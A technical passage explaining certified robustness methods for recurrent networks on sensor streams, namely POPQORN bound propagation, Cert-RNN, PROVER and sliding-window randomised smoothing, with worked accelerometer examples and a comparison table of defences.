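$$c_t = \sigma(v_f)\odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(v_i)\odot\tanh(v_g), \qquad h_t = \sigma(v_o)\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, enclose each product between two planes. Take the forget gate of a single unit, with $v$ for its input and $z$ for the old cell value. Suppose the earlier calculation has shown that $v$ lies between 1 and 3 and $z$ between 1 and 2. The smallest possible product is $\sigma(1)\times 1 = 0.73$ and the largest is $\sigma(3)\times 2 = 1.91$, so constant bounds leave a gap of 1.17. Sloping planes do much better:

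$$0.731 + 0.110(v-1) + 0.731(z-1) \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; 0.732 + 0.210(v-1) + 0.821(z-1).$$

The two planes are at most about 0.29 apart over the whole range. Ko and colleagues use gradient descent to find such planes separately for each product.

The planes are linear in $v$ and $z$, and $v$ is linear in the current reading and the previous hidden state. To find an upper bound on a class score, the program starts at the readout and replaces each product by its upper plane if its coefficient is positive and by its lower plane if negative. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the first reading. The result is a linear function of the readings, whose maximum within the budget has a simple formula.

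If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all other classes, no perturbation within that budget can change the label. The program raises or lowers $\varepsilon$ and repeats the calculation to find the largest budget it can certify. It can also restrict the perturbation to some of the time steps, which would model an attacker who controls a sensor only briefly.

### Why the bounds loosen over time

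Each pair of planes leaves a gap that carries over to later steps. A wider range for the hidden state widens the input range of the next gate, where the planes then fit less closely. The following state matrices can then enlarge the accumulated gap, just as they enlarge a real error.

Bounds that treat each unit separately can loosen even without any nonlinearity. If the joint state of two units rotates by 45 degrees at every step, their combined error never grows. But if the program tracks only a range for each unit's error, starting at −0.01 to 0.01, the possible errors form a square, and the rotated square extends beyond those limits. The limits must therefore widen by a factor of √2 at each step, and after 20 steps they are 1,024 times as wide. Sloping planes avoid this particular problem because they track how the units depend on the same readings.

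Ko and colleagues certified plain recurrent networks and LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits in pieces. The certified budget and the smallest perturbation found by a Carlini-Wagner attack both generally fell as the number of steps increased, so part of the decline in the certified budget reflects a real loss of robustness on longer sequences.

Before bounding the output, the program has to calculate ranges for the states at all earlier steps, and each of those calculations is similar to the final one. On 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14, or about 4 and 23 minutes per sample on one processor. At that rate, a 128-reading window would take three and a half hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of steps, and more than 30 hours if it grew with the square. These processors are old,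 and the time also depends on the size of the network.

A newer method, Cert-RNN (2021), gives tighter bounds than POPQORN and runs at least 19 times as fast, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022). At that rate, the 14-step LSTM would take just over a minute per sample. Cert-RNN represents the possible states by a zonotope, a shape that records how several units depend on the same source of uncertainty. In the rotation example, the zonotope turns with the state.

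*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVER, which was significantly more precise than POPQORN. One version of PROVER adjusts its bounding planes to the property being proved, and it kept its precision better in LSTMs with more layers. All the methods compared certified smaller perturbation budgets for early time steps than for later ones, as expected if approximation gaps accumulate on the way to the output.

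Even a fast verifier certifies only the windows it has examined. Each window on a live stream is new, so the defender can either certify a sample of stored windows and report the share that passed, or run the verifier on every incoming window, which is far too slow at these speeds. In stateful deployment, the number of steps also has no limit, so the bounds eventually become useless unless the network is contracting.

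### Randomised smoothing over a sliding window

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input so that a small malicious change makes little difference to what the network receives. The usual version classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, put the number of copies at around a million. At that number, Kızılateş's faster chip, which needs 1.18 seconds per window, would take almost two weeks to produce one label.

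They use only one noisy copy and guarantee the average accuracy over the stream instead of each label. They assume an attacker who sits between the sensor and the model, knows all the weights and can alter every item in the stream. The stronger version of this attacker can alter the same item differently in each window that contains it. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average size of the changes, so the attacker can make larger changes at important moments and smaller ones elsewhere.

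Suppose each prediction depends on the last $w$ items, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. An attacker who moves an item by a distance $d$ shifts the centre of its noise distribution by $d$. The old and new distributions still overlap, and the part that doesn't overlap is

$$\psi(d) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Changing that item can't lower the expected accuracy of any prediction by more than $\psi(d)$. Each item affects at most $w$ predictions, so the average accuracy falls by at most

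$$w\,\psi(\varepsilon).$$

The total is largest when the attacker spreads the budget evenly, because $\psi$ rises more and more slowly. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the stream. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points when $w = 2$ and at most 40 when $w = 10$.

For activity recognition, Kumar and colleagues used the same six activities and 50 Hz sampling as in the accelerometer example, but with six channels. Each item was a five-second block of 250 readings, and $w$ was 2. The network was convolutional. The attacker went through the stream in order, altered only the newest block and used its budget only when the change produced a wrong label. The smoothed model's accuracy under attack stayed above the guaranteed minimum, and smaller windows gave better guarantees. The noise had a standard deviation of 4 to 10, which would overwhelm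 readings in g, so the signals presumably used another scale.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network inside the window, so it also covers an LSTM or GRU that resets its state before each window. In the accelerometer example, an item could be a block of 64 three-axis readings (192 numbers), with two items per window. If the attacker changes every number by 0.05 g, each block moves by $0.05\sqrt{192}$, or 0.69 g. To guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than 20 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.8 g, far more than most of the movement in everyday walking. If the perturbation were ten times smaller, the noise could be ten times smaller too.

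The guarantee also depends on the choice of items. If the model made a new prediction after every reading, $w$ would be 128, and for changes of 0.005 g or less the guaranteed loss would be about eight times as large as with two blocks of 64. Predicting less often therefore gives a better guarantee, even though each prediction still uses 2.56 seconds of signal.

An average can also hide a serious failure. An hour contains about 2,800 windows, so a guarantee that accuracy drops by at most 5 points still allows about 140 more wrong labels. These could all occur in the same three minutes, which might be when the wearer needs help.

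A network in stateful deployment has no fixed $w$. Kumar and colleagues note that existing guarantees for such models weaken as the stream gets longer and eventually become meaningless.

### Choosing a defence

The table compares the defences by the attacks they cover, their cost and whether they work on an unbroken stream without resets.

| Defence | Coverage | Cost | Stateful deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
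| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to those in training; no proof | About $K+1$ times normal training | Untested in these studies; training would need long streams |
| State resets | Effects that would outlast a window | Loss of older context; often repeated computation | Ends it by design |
| Contracting recurrence | Every perturbation within the budget, if the margin is large enough | Shorter memory | Yes |
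| Detection | Signals that break a known pattern | False alarms and usually a second model | Possible, but missed changes stay in the state |
| Bound propagation | Every perturbation of a checked window | Minutes to hours per window with POPQORN | Only for a limited number of steps |
| Sliding-window smoothing | Average accuracy over the stream | Noisy input and lower clean accuracy | No |

Adversarial training and contraction are the easiest defences to use on a microcontroller because all their extra computation happens before deployment. A defender can use both and add a detector that resets the hidden state after an alarm. The reset would remove the attack's effects on the hidden state, but each false alarm would also erase the context the network had built up.
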